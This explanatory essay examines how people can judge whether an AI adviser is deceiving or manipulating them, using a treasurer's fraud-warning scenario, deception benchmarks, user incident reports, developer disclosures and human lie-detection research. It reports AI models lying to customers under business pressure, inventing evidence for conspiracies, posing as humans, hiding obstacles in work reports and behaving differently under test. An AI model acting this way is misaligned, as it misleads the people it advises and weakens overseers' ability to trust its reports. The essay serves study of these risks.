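# Trust and deception in AI advisers: how people judge whether an AI is lying to manipulate them

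## What does it mean for an AI adviser to lie to manipulate someone?

People ask AI systems for advice about money, health, work and family, and they act on the answers. An AI adviser is any AI system whose statements a person uses to decide what to believe or do. Most today are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Their advice is sometimes wrong, and researchers have recorded cases of AI systems deceiving their users. Someone making an important decision may therefore have to judge whether the adviser is being honest as well as whether its advice is right.

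Suppose a company treasurer has an outgoing payment, and the AI assistant in her payment software tells her that it is fraudulent and that she must stop it within ten minutes. A colleague says the assistant is lying, and she remembers that it misled her last month. If she ignores the warning and it is right, the company loses the money. But if the warning is wrong, stopping the payment leaves a supplier unpaid, and she may have done exactly what somebody else wanted her to do.

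### Four explanations of one warning

The warning may be true. A fraudster may have written to the accounts department in the supplier's name and changed the bank details, and the assistant may have noticed the change.

The warning may also be an honest mistake. Perhaps the supplier really moved to another bank, and the assistant mistook an ordinary change for a suspicious one. Language models also produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, which researchers call hallucinations, and a hallucinated warning is an honest mistake too.

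Or, if the treasurer had typed a minute earlier that something about this payment bothered her, the assistant may be telling her what she seems to want to hear. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to go along with the user. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, trace it partly to training models on people's preferences among answers, which can reward agreeable replies even if nobody planned it.

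The colleague's darker explanation is that the assistant has a hidden objective, a goal that it pursues in the conversation without telling her. This objective can come from the operator, the company that deploys the assistant. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduces a test called KnownLieBench, gives the example of a customer-service agent that knows a customer has a right to a refund on her card, while the business would rather keep the money in-house. An attacker can also supply the objective, for instance by planting instructions in an email the assistant reads that lead it to talk the treasurer into moving the money to a "safe" account. The objective can also come from training. If a developer rewarded the assistant for every payment that users stopped, it could learn to get users to stop payments whether or not they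 were fraudulent, although nobody had asked for that.

The warning could be true even if the assistant has a hidden objective. An assistant that earns its operator a fee for each stopped payment would report real frauds as well as imaginary ones. So the treasurer needs to work out both whether the assistant is deceiving her and whether the payment is fraudulent, and her colleague has suggested an answer only to the first question.

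### Lies, deception, manipulation and persuasion

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out a traditional one with four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false, and someone who repeats a falsehood she believes is not lying. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies in this sense when he tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but by bad luck the comrade is there.

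A lie is a statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes but is meant to be believed by the listener. The assistant would be lying if it told the treasurer that the bank had flagged the payee this morning, but answered any neutral question about the bank's messages by saying there were none.

Deception is broader than lying. It means causing a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's goal, and it can be done by omission. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a scenario from a study of attitudes to robots, in which a robot films a visitor while cleaning a house. The visitor does not know it has a camera, and the robot says nothing. A true statement can also mislead. The assistant might tell the treasurer that the payee's account is only three weeks old but leave out the supplier's signed letter announcing the new account. The traditional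 definition of lying excludes omissions and misleading truths, though some philosophers would widen it to include them. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it is not deception, because deception has to cause a false belief.

Manipulation means steering someone's beliefs or choices by hiding the aim or bypassing their judgement, and it doesn't require a falsehood. Suppose the assistant tried to keep the treasurer from calling the bank by reminding her that everyone would blame her for the loss. The reminder might be accurate, but it would work by making her too afraid to think clearly. Persuasion also tries to change what a person believes or does, but it can work through reasons the person can examine. The assistant would be persuading the treasurer if it set the old and new account numbers side by side, gave the date of the change and suggested that she compare them with the supplier's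 contract.

The boundary between deception and manipulation is less clear than this. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as a mechanism of manipulation, on the grounds that it always bypasses a person's capacity to decide rationally. That seems right in this case, because someone who reasons well from a false premise has still lost control of the conclusion. To lie to manipulate, in the colleague's sense, is to state something that conflicts with one's own view of the facts in order to serve an aim the listener cannot see.

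*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the question of whose aim makes something manipulation. On one common account, manipulation is a kind of trickery, which requires an intention. If AI systems have no intentions, the manipulator must be a designer or an operator, and in some cases there may be no such person. The assistant that learned to get payments stopped is one such case. The treasurer loses as much as she would if someone had intended what it did, which is a good reason to define manipulation by the steering and the concealed aim, regardless of where that aim came from.

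### Can a language model lie at all?

Under the traditional definition, lying means saying something you believe is false with the intention to mislead. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions.

Sceptics argue that a model cannot lie if it has no beliefs and makes no decisions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who tied the concept of assertion to deciding to say something that does or does not mirror what one believes. A model that decides and believes nothing would assert nothing in this sense, and would have no belief of its own to misrepresent. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, lists two other ways sceptics explain a model's humanlike text. The model may repeat patterns of language from its training data, or it may play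 a character, in which case any beliefs belong to the character rather than the model. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, object that the role-play view has many versions and that it is unclear what each predicts, which makes it hard to test against the view that models have mental states.

Another sceptical argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced with indifference to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the term to language models and treats it as a broader category than hallucination or sycophancy. An assistant indifferent to truth would have warned the treasurer because a warning fitted the conversation. It would not be lying, but it would not quite be honestly mistaken either, because it was not trying to be accurate.

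Those who think models have beliefs reply that people attribute beliefs to one another because doing so explains and predicts behaviour, and that the same attributions work for models. But, as Thormann notes, models also behave in unstable ways that are hard to reconcile with holding a belief. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, one can accept that models do not believe or decide and still hold that a model's declarative sentences pass on information in fundamentally the way a person's assertions do. *AI assertion* instead argues that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes an intermediate position and calls present chatbots "proto-asserters". On this view, belief and understanding come in degrees, and people may hold a chatbot to the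 norms of assertion much as they do a small child who has not yet fully grasped those norms.

Researchers who want to measure lying define it by behaviour. A model lies when it says X in one context but reliably says not-X when nothing is at stake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this definition into a procedure in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask the model about a fact three times in neutral words, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect ones. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. They also give the model a prompt in which a false statement would be useful, and count its reply as a lie if it contradicts those earlier answers, but not if it is evasive. KnownLieBench applies the method to longer conversations. The model must first show, in answer to a neutral question, that it knows what the customer is owed. It only then receives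 a private business objective that favours denying the claim, with no instruction to lie.

This definition leaves out intention almost entirely. Ren and colleagues keep intention in their wording, but they build it into their scenarios and do not check for it separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) explicitly drops intention and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. Neither method is designed to detect omissions or misleading truths.

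A contradiction between two answers can also have an innocent explanation, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model that plays a secret agent and assures a fictional president that his documents are safe may be deceiving nobody. A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. If Google's Gemini is told that it is Qwen, another company's model, it may be sincere when it introduces itself as Qwen, even though it contradicts what it says elsewhere. Other false statements are closer to reflexes, such as when a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice does so, much as an opossum plays dead. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent believes. To tell reflexes from bluffs, the paper suggests checking whether the behaviour changes with the target's beliefs.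 If a dog that has learned to whine at the door to be let into the garden keeps whining after its owner has plainly stopped believing it, the whining is probably closer to a reflex.

Some accounts of deception set conditions that do not mention the model's beliefs. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) requires, as a minimum, only that a system be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move its audience away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Thormann objects that such conditions would count plain error as deception if they had to serve as full definitions, which neither philosopher claims they do. In his example, a model has absorbed from internet forums the false belief that there is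 a standard seahorse emoji, and sincerely passes this on with a link. Tarsney's wording covers the case, and so does Dung's if convincing the user serves the model's goal of pleasing her. The main reason to prefer the comparison with neutral answers is that it does not count this error as deception, since the model would say the same about the seahorse with nothing at stake.

Some critics think the field infers motive from behaviour too quickly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, and criticises its lack of hypotheses and control conditions. The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible. Its criticism is a fair warning against inferring malice from a contradiction, but the contradiction itself is still what is most useful to the treasurer. What happens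 to the money may depend on whether the assistant would give her a different answer in a neutral setting, but it will not depend on whether the assistant has a mind.

### Competence and honesty

Trusting an adviser's competence means expecting its beliefs to be usually true, while trusting its honesty means expecting it to say what it believes. Ren and colleagues measure the two separately, comparing a model's beliefs with the facts to assess accuracy and its statements with its beliefs to assess honesty. They object that developers often treat scores on factual tests as a sign of honesty, even though a model can raise its score just by knowing more.

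The treasurer could make the same mistake. A long run of correct fraud warnings is good evidence that the assistant can recognise fraud, but weaker evidence that it is honest, because telling the truth in those cases may not have hurt its operator's interests. Last month's episode is also ambiguous, since it may have been an error or a deception, and people have trouble telling the two apart. If she doubts the assistant's competence, she can ask for its reasons and check them for errors. If she doubts its honesty, she needs evidence from outside the conversation, because the assistant could also be lying about its reasons.

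### How much a piece of evidence should count

Probability theory has a rule for changing one's mind by the right amount, Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. The treasurer starts from a prior, the probability that she gives to deception before she considers the evidence in question. She then asks how many times more probable that evidence is if the assistant is deceiving her than if it is not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is a multiplication:

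new odds of deception = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that she puts the chance of deception at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. She asks the assistant which detail of the payment aroused its suspicion, and it cannot name one. She guesses that this would happen in 60 per cent of cases of deception and in 20 per cent of all other cases, a likelihood ratio of 3. The figures are invented, and the sum is:

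1/19 × 3 = 3/19, or a probability of 3/22, about 14 per cent

Deception is now almost three times as probable as it was, but still improbable. A likelihood ratio of 1 would not have changed her estimate, however suspicious the evidence felt. The assistant's confident tone has a ratio of about 1 if the assistant writes that way whether or not it is deceiving her. She can multiply the ratios from several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. If the colleague calls the assistant a liar solely because of what happened last month, she should count his accusation and her memory of the episode as one piece of evidence.

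The remaining 86 per cent covers true warnings, honest mistakes and any sycophancy that falls short of deception, so it is not the probability that the payment is fraudulent. An assistant that cannot name a suspicious detail may well be guessing. The reply that raises the chance of deception from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 7 may therefore also shift much of the remaining probability from a true warning to an honest mistake.

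## How often do AI systems deceive the people they advise?

The 5 per cent chance of deception in the treasurer's sum was made up. Nobody seems to have published the ideal replacement, a count of how often AI advisers deceive people in everyday use. The available evidence is a set of staged conversations, a collection of user complaints, and some admissions by developers.

### When honesty costs the company money

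The most useful numbers come from KnownLieBench, the customer-service test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. It has 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, health-insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In each case, a legal source or a retailer's official policy determines the right answer. The customer is entitled to what she asks for in 64 cases and should be refused in 48. The refusal cases test whether the model or the grader confuses a justified refusal with a lie.

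Each test opens with the neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the researchers score the conversation only if the model answers it correctly. Most models answered correctly in more than 95 per cent of cases where the customer had a valid claim.

The model then receives one of three private instructions. The first is to resolve the request accurately. The second includes a business reason to refuse. In the refund cases, the model is told that the shop is under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds, that a refund will count against the model's performance record, and that it should avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation". The third is to deny the refund, and it includes false explanations to copy.

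Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays the customer. It starts with high, medium or low trust in the assistant, which determines how readily it checks the assistant's claims against the policy. Its trust carries over from case to case and falls most when it catches a lie. Afterwards a grader, GPT-5.1, reads the transcript and records a lie only if it can quote a false claim by the assistant. On 60 sample items the grader agreed with human annotators about 93 per cent of the time, though the annotators rejected about 9 per cent of the lies it reported.

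When told to be accurate, no model with a reported result lied in more than 2.1 per cent of conversations. When given a business reason to refuse, the 18 models lied in an average of 24 to 25 per cent of conversations, and when ordered to deceive, they lied in about 69 per cent. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the difference, because the models had shown that they knew the right answer and rarely got it wrong without a conflict of interest.

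The 24 to 25 per cent figure describes assistants under strong pressure from their operator, since "by any means" comes close to permission to lie. It also includes lies that invent fees and deadlines, which the opening question did not cover. When the researchers counted only lies from conversations in which the assistant never disclosed the customer's real entitlement, the rate for the 15 models they could check fell from 21.9 to 14.7 per cent. But the test misses deception that relies only on omission or true statements.

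Hardly any model lies at the average rate. When given a business reason to lie, six of the 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, lied in fewer than 5 per cent of conversations, whatever the customer's level of trust. Eleven lied in more than 20 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. An order to lie also affected models very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lying rate rose from between 9 and 16 per cent to more than 85 per cent, while GPT-5.5 told no recorded lies under either instruction. The average therefore depends on which models were tested.

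The use of a simulated customer also limits the results. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18 per cent of lies succeeded against a distrustful customer and 58 per cent against a trusting one. In most areas, success meant that the customer missed the lie and did not get the remedy. However, the researchers had told the trusting customer to check less, so it was likely to catch fewer lies. The experiment cannot show how many lies real people would catch, or how much trust they would lose after catching one. Real customers may also lose their temper, give up or threaten to sue, and nobody knows whether the models would lie more or less to them. It is mildly reassuring that the rate of lying barely changed with the customer's trust, but all the customers were the same program with slightly different instructions.

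### Complaints from users

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI scheming outside the laboratory. The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for posts published between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or an alarmed reaction, and include either a link to a shared chat or an image, since users often post screenshots of their conversations.

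The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded almost 95 per cent of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, under instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and the researchers merged those about the same event to get 698 incidents. Two human reviewers also scored 52 posts, and the model's scores matched their consensus slightly better than the reviewers' scores had matched each other.

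Not all of the 698 incidents involved lying, because the researchers counted any behaviour that was either covert or contrary to what the user or developer wanted. An agent that openly ignored an instruction therefore qualifies. The evidence is also often modest, with 516 incidents receiving a 5, the lowest passing score, and none receiving a 9. The deception that the researchers did find most often concerned faked work. The treasurer's assistant, for example, might claim to have checked a bank record that it never opened.

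Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI increased 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints does not explain the whole rise. But developers also released several models with greater autonomy during those months. If people gave AI agents many more tasks, incidents could increase even if each task was no more likely to involve deception. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

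We can't turn the count into a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations the incidents came from. If there were a billion, 698 incidents would be about 7 in every 10 million, but most users who run into a problem may never post about it. People on X are more likely than others to work in technology, so the sample probably has too many coding agents and too few chatbots that advise on health or schoolwork. Confidentiality stops some professionals from sharing transcripts. Some screenshots may be fake, and some apparent schemes may be malfunctions. The researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, and one reason to agree is that users can't report deceptions they never notice.

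*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue kept by the AI testing organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, and in 5 its actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. Since METR selected the cases for their misbehaviour, 25 out of 44 doesn't show how often agents deceive people in general. Both collections are good evidence that deception happens in real use, but the treasurer can't use either to estimate how likely an AI adviser is to deceive.

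### What developers report about their own models

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had fallen short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". This admission is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault that prevents a product launch, but the press accounts don't give a rate of deception.

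Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model with this fault had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain found it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI still plans to build later versions on the same base model, with further training that rewards the right behaviour.

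Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* had called GPT-6 Astra the "most intelligent and aligned model in the world". The later decision to shelve a model does not contradict that claim, which concerned the previous version, but it does mean that a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, had already reported on other cases the company disclosed, including models that fabricated information.

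OpenAI also publishes system cards, which describe how it tested a model and what it found. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, has separate sections on deceptive interactions with users and on "blocker deception". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has a "blocker deception" heading. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An assistant with this fault might tell the treasurer that it had reviewed the payee without mentioning that the supplier's file had failed to open. She could form a false belief as a result, even though KnownLieBench would not count the omission as a lie.

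Models can sometimes recognise developers' tests, which makes the results less reliable. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look more honest than it is. Tests can also make models look worse than they are. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), an article on a post that OpenAI published in December, mentions a study in which models that tended to adapt their behaviour to tests obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. The article adds that fixed tests cover only known problems, and that audits designed to provoke bad behaviour do not show how often it occurs in practice. Because the bias can go in either direction, the treasurer cannot correct a published result by adding a standard margin.

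### Choosing a prior

All these findings depend on the model, its instructions, who deployed it and what that party gains from a false answer. Someone who knows little about the model can still make a rough estimate from the KnownLieBench averages, by asking how likely it is that the assistant has an order to lie, or a reason to lie without an order:

prior = 0.69 × P(order to lie) + 0.25 × P(reason to lie, but no order) + 0.01 × P(neither)

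The 0.01 is a round figure for conversations without a conflict of interest. The table applies the formula to three advisers. The probabilities in its second, third and fourth columns are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. The last column shows the chance of deception after a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, such as the assistant's failure to name a suspicious detail in the earlier example.

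| Adviser | Order to lie | Reason, but no order | Neither | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 1% | 4% | 95% | 3% | 8% |
| Seller's chatbot | 5% | 50% | 45% | 16% | 37% |
| Unknown agent | 30% | 30% | 40% | 29% | 55% |

The user chose the ordinary assistant herself, and its operator gains little from her decision. It has a small chance of being ordered to lie because attackers can plant instructions in what it reads. The figures for the seller's chatbot apply when an honest answer would cost the seller money, such as when she asks whether she can have a refund. If she asks about opening hours, the chatbot has no more reason to lie than an ordinary assistant. The unknown agent contacted her uninvited, and she cannot find out who runs it.

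Knowing the model would change these estimates a good deal. Using each model's own test results instead of the averages, with the same guesses about the seller, gives a prior of about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 32 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But customers often cannot see which model a chatbot runs on. The average may also be too low for the unknown agent, because a fraudster can choose a model that follows orders to lie. Thirteen of the 18 models in KnownLieBench lied in more than 80 per cent of conversations when ordered to. If the agent's rate of lying under orders is 90 per cent instead of 69, its prior rises from 29 to 35 per cent.

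The formula's rates come from arguments over refunds and similar claims, and it covers lies but not misleading omissions, so its results are starting points and may well be too low. For the treasurer, 5 per cent is reasonable if her assistant's operator has no stake in the payment. If she learned that the operator earned a fee for every payment she stopped, the figure for the seller's chatbot would be more suitable. The odds of deception are about seven times as high in the table's second row as in its first, a difference more than twice the effect of the assistant's failure to name a suspicious detail.

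## Can people tell when an AI is misleading them?

Research on lies between humans gives the treasurer little reason to expect that she would notice if the assistant lied to her. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths.

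The judges called 47 per cent of lies deceptive and 39 per cent of truths deceptive, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47 divided by 39). If the treasurer judges as well as they did and starts from a 5 per cent chance of deception, she should raise her estimate to about 6 per cent if she feels the assistant is lying and lower it to a little over 4 per cent if she feels it is honest.

The 54 per cent figure also depends on how often people in the experiments lied. According to *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, an even split between lies and truths is standard in this research. If only one statement in 20 were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60 per cent of the time, because they identify truths more accurately than lies. But someone who believed every statement would be right 95 per cent of the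 time.

### Why people usually believe what they hear

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them, without considering that it might be a lie, unless something makes them suspicious. He calls this the truth default. It leaves people open to deception, but he thinks the benefits outweigh that risk, because communication depends on the truth default and most people are honest most of the time. In *When to believe lies*, an online IAI article, he adds that checking every piece of information people receive would be an unthinkable burden.

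Levine lists several triggers that can end the default. The listener may see that the speaker has a motive to lie or a suspicious demeanour. The story may be incoherent or conflict with facts the listener knows. A third party may warn the listener, as the colleague warned the treasurer. Even then, people may go on believing. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, published in 1990, researchers made participants highly suspicious, but they still leaned towards judging statements true. He reports never seeing the opposite tendency in his own data.

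The psychologist Chris Street has a rival explanation, the adaptive lie detector account. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two theories. On Street's account, people weigh the information they have by how informative they think it is, roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. The same process can lead to belief or disbelief, and neither is the default. When the clues are poor, people rely on the base rate, their sense of how often people lie in that kind of situation. Because people are usually honest, this usually leads to belief.

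Both theories therefore predict that the treasurer will trust her assistant on an ordinary day. They differ more where lies are common. Suppose she gets a normal-looking offer on a website that she knows is full of fraudulent chatbots. Street's account predicts that she will lean towards disbelief, because the base rate is all she has to go on. Levine's theory allows that knowing about the fraud may make her think about deception, but his results suggest that she could still lean towards belief. The theories also seem to differ about small clues. If people weigh every clue, slightly odd details should each lower her trust a little, whereas under the truth default they should have no effect until she becomes suspicious.

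People may have a truth default, meaning they believe what they are told without considering that it might be a lie. This is hard to test because asking "Is this a lie?" makes people consider the possibility, and they are rarely asked this outside the laboratory. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies his truth-default theory to AI, starting with students who used hallucinated references. An invented reference can look just like a real one, so a student who doesn't look it up may have no reason to doubt it.

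### What happens when an AI argues for something false

Experiments with AI have mostly measured whether people believe false claims rather than whether they can spot a liar. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the experiments discussed here, with 3,996 American adults in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four studies, the researchers also allowed the AI to invent evidence.

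The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in a theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, produced nearly the same results in the second study. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. The conversations typically lasted five to six minutes.

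One participant in the second study thought there was a 49 per cent chance that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

Participants also liked the misleading AI better. In the first study, those who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the case against. They also found the AI more informative and more collaborative. Their general trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people who heard the case against. This difference is small, and in the second study it narrowly missed statistical significance. Costello and colleagues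 suggest that the misleading AI seemed more collaborative in part because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so an AI that argued against those theories was contradicting their judgement. More worryingly, participants rated the two versions as about equally unbiased, even though they had read a consent form warning that some of the information might be inaccurate.

The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least in the short term. After participants had heard the AI's case for the theory, the researchers told them it had probably given them false information. A new copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. The researchers measured this immediately, so nobody knows how long the correction lasted. Participants got both the admission and the rebuttal,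 so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and people deceived outside an experiment may get neither.

Giving reasons makes a false answer more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict on each headline, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

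A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned it in advance. Honest explanations also had less room to change people's ratings if their first ratings were mostly right.

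People who are good at resisting a tempting wrong answer did no better against the deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. For false headlines, explanations were slightly less convincing when they did not support their own verdict. The estimated effect for true headlines was almost as large but not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the effect differs between true and false headlines.

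*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included another group who judged trivia. One of its printed examples has the labels reversed, listing "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The main results don't depend on this item, but the mistake shows that a plausible explanation can mislead even careful readers.

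Deception can also build up over a longer relationship. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning a victim's affection before asking for money. The researchers told 22 participants that they would text with two people for a week. One partner was a trained human and the other was an AI posing as one. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

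Participants reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human, and a stronger sense of connection. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human. With so few participants, these percentages are very uncertain. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. The experiment is still good evidence that an AI can win people's trust while deceiving them about what it is. The treasurer's case is different because she already knows that her assistant is an AI.

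Some participants had doubts. One asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." Yet after the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

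Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight: once people knew that an AI was involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. The question may also have become easier. During the week, participants would have had to think of the possibility themselves, but afterwards they only had to choose between two candidates, knowing that one was an AI. Both theories of lie detection can explain the improvement. The announcement was a trigger in Levine's theory, and in Street's it raised the base rate to one in two.

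### Why the usual signs don't work

People around the world believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, according to Levine (2018). An AI that communicates by text has no eyes or voice to show these signs. This matters less than it seems, because the signs are unreliable in humans too, but someone who relies on them may mistake their absence for honesty.

People who seem incompetent also tend to seem dishonest. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combines 153 samples of people judging possible lies and reports a strong correlation, 0.59, between seeming incompetent and being judged deceptive. A human who invents a story may hesitate or lose track of the details. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so a false answer doesn't necessarily make it look incompetent. In the romance experiment, people's doubts usually came from how much the AI seemed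 to know.

Incoherence is also a less useful sign of deception, because an AI can give plausible reasons for either side. In Costello and colleagues' first two studies, the same model argued for and against the theories under instructions that differed only in which side to take. If the treasurer asks her assistant why the payment is fraudulent, it may explain coherently why it is, but it might have argued just as coherently for paying if it had been given the opposite aim.

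A user can still catch a false statement if it conflicts with something she knows. For example, the assistant might say that a supplier has never used a particular bank when she remembers paying into the supplier's account there. But an AI can produce claims much faster than anyone can check them. In Costello and colleagues' first three studies, each conversation contained about 12 or 13 specific, checkable claims that bore on the theory, while the participant typed only about 120 words. A motive to lie may also be hidden, because users often cannot see an AI adviser's instructions or who wrote them.

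People might detect lies better if they knew which features of a statement distinguish lies from truths. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this idea in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, using AI judges instead of human ones. Four language models judged 700 true and false statements by people, including hotel reviews and courtroom testimony. They judged each statement both with and without access to research on one of seven theories of deception. They were right 54.5 per cent of the time with the research and 54.6 per cent without it, almost exactly the human average.

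The choice of theory changed how often the models judged statements to be true, from 32 per cent with one theory to 88 per cent with truth-default theory, but it hardly changed their accuracy. Similarly, if the treasurer resolved to be more suspicious, she might reject more lies but also more honest warnings. The statements came from humans, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone can recognise an AI's lies from their wording.

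When Costello and colleagues pooled their four studies, participants who trusted AI more had changed their beliefs more, whether the AI argued for or against the theory. Frequent users of AI had changed theirs less, as had people with more education, though only slightly. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. The researchers' measure adds together movement towards the theory and movement away from it, so it can show that frequent users are harder to persuade, but not whether they are better at telling good arguments from bad.

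### Does the truth have an advantage?

One hopeful argument is that people should do better against AI deception than these results suggest, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them and people find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. If AI makes arguments almost effortless to produce, the side with the better evidence should win. The opposing argument is that a dishonest adviser can use all the evidence an honest one can, and can also invent whatever would be most convincing.

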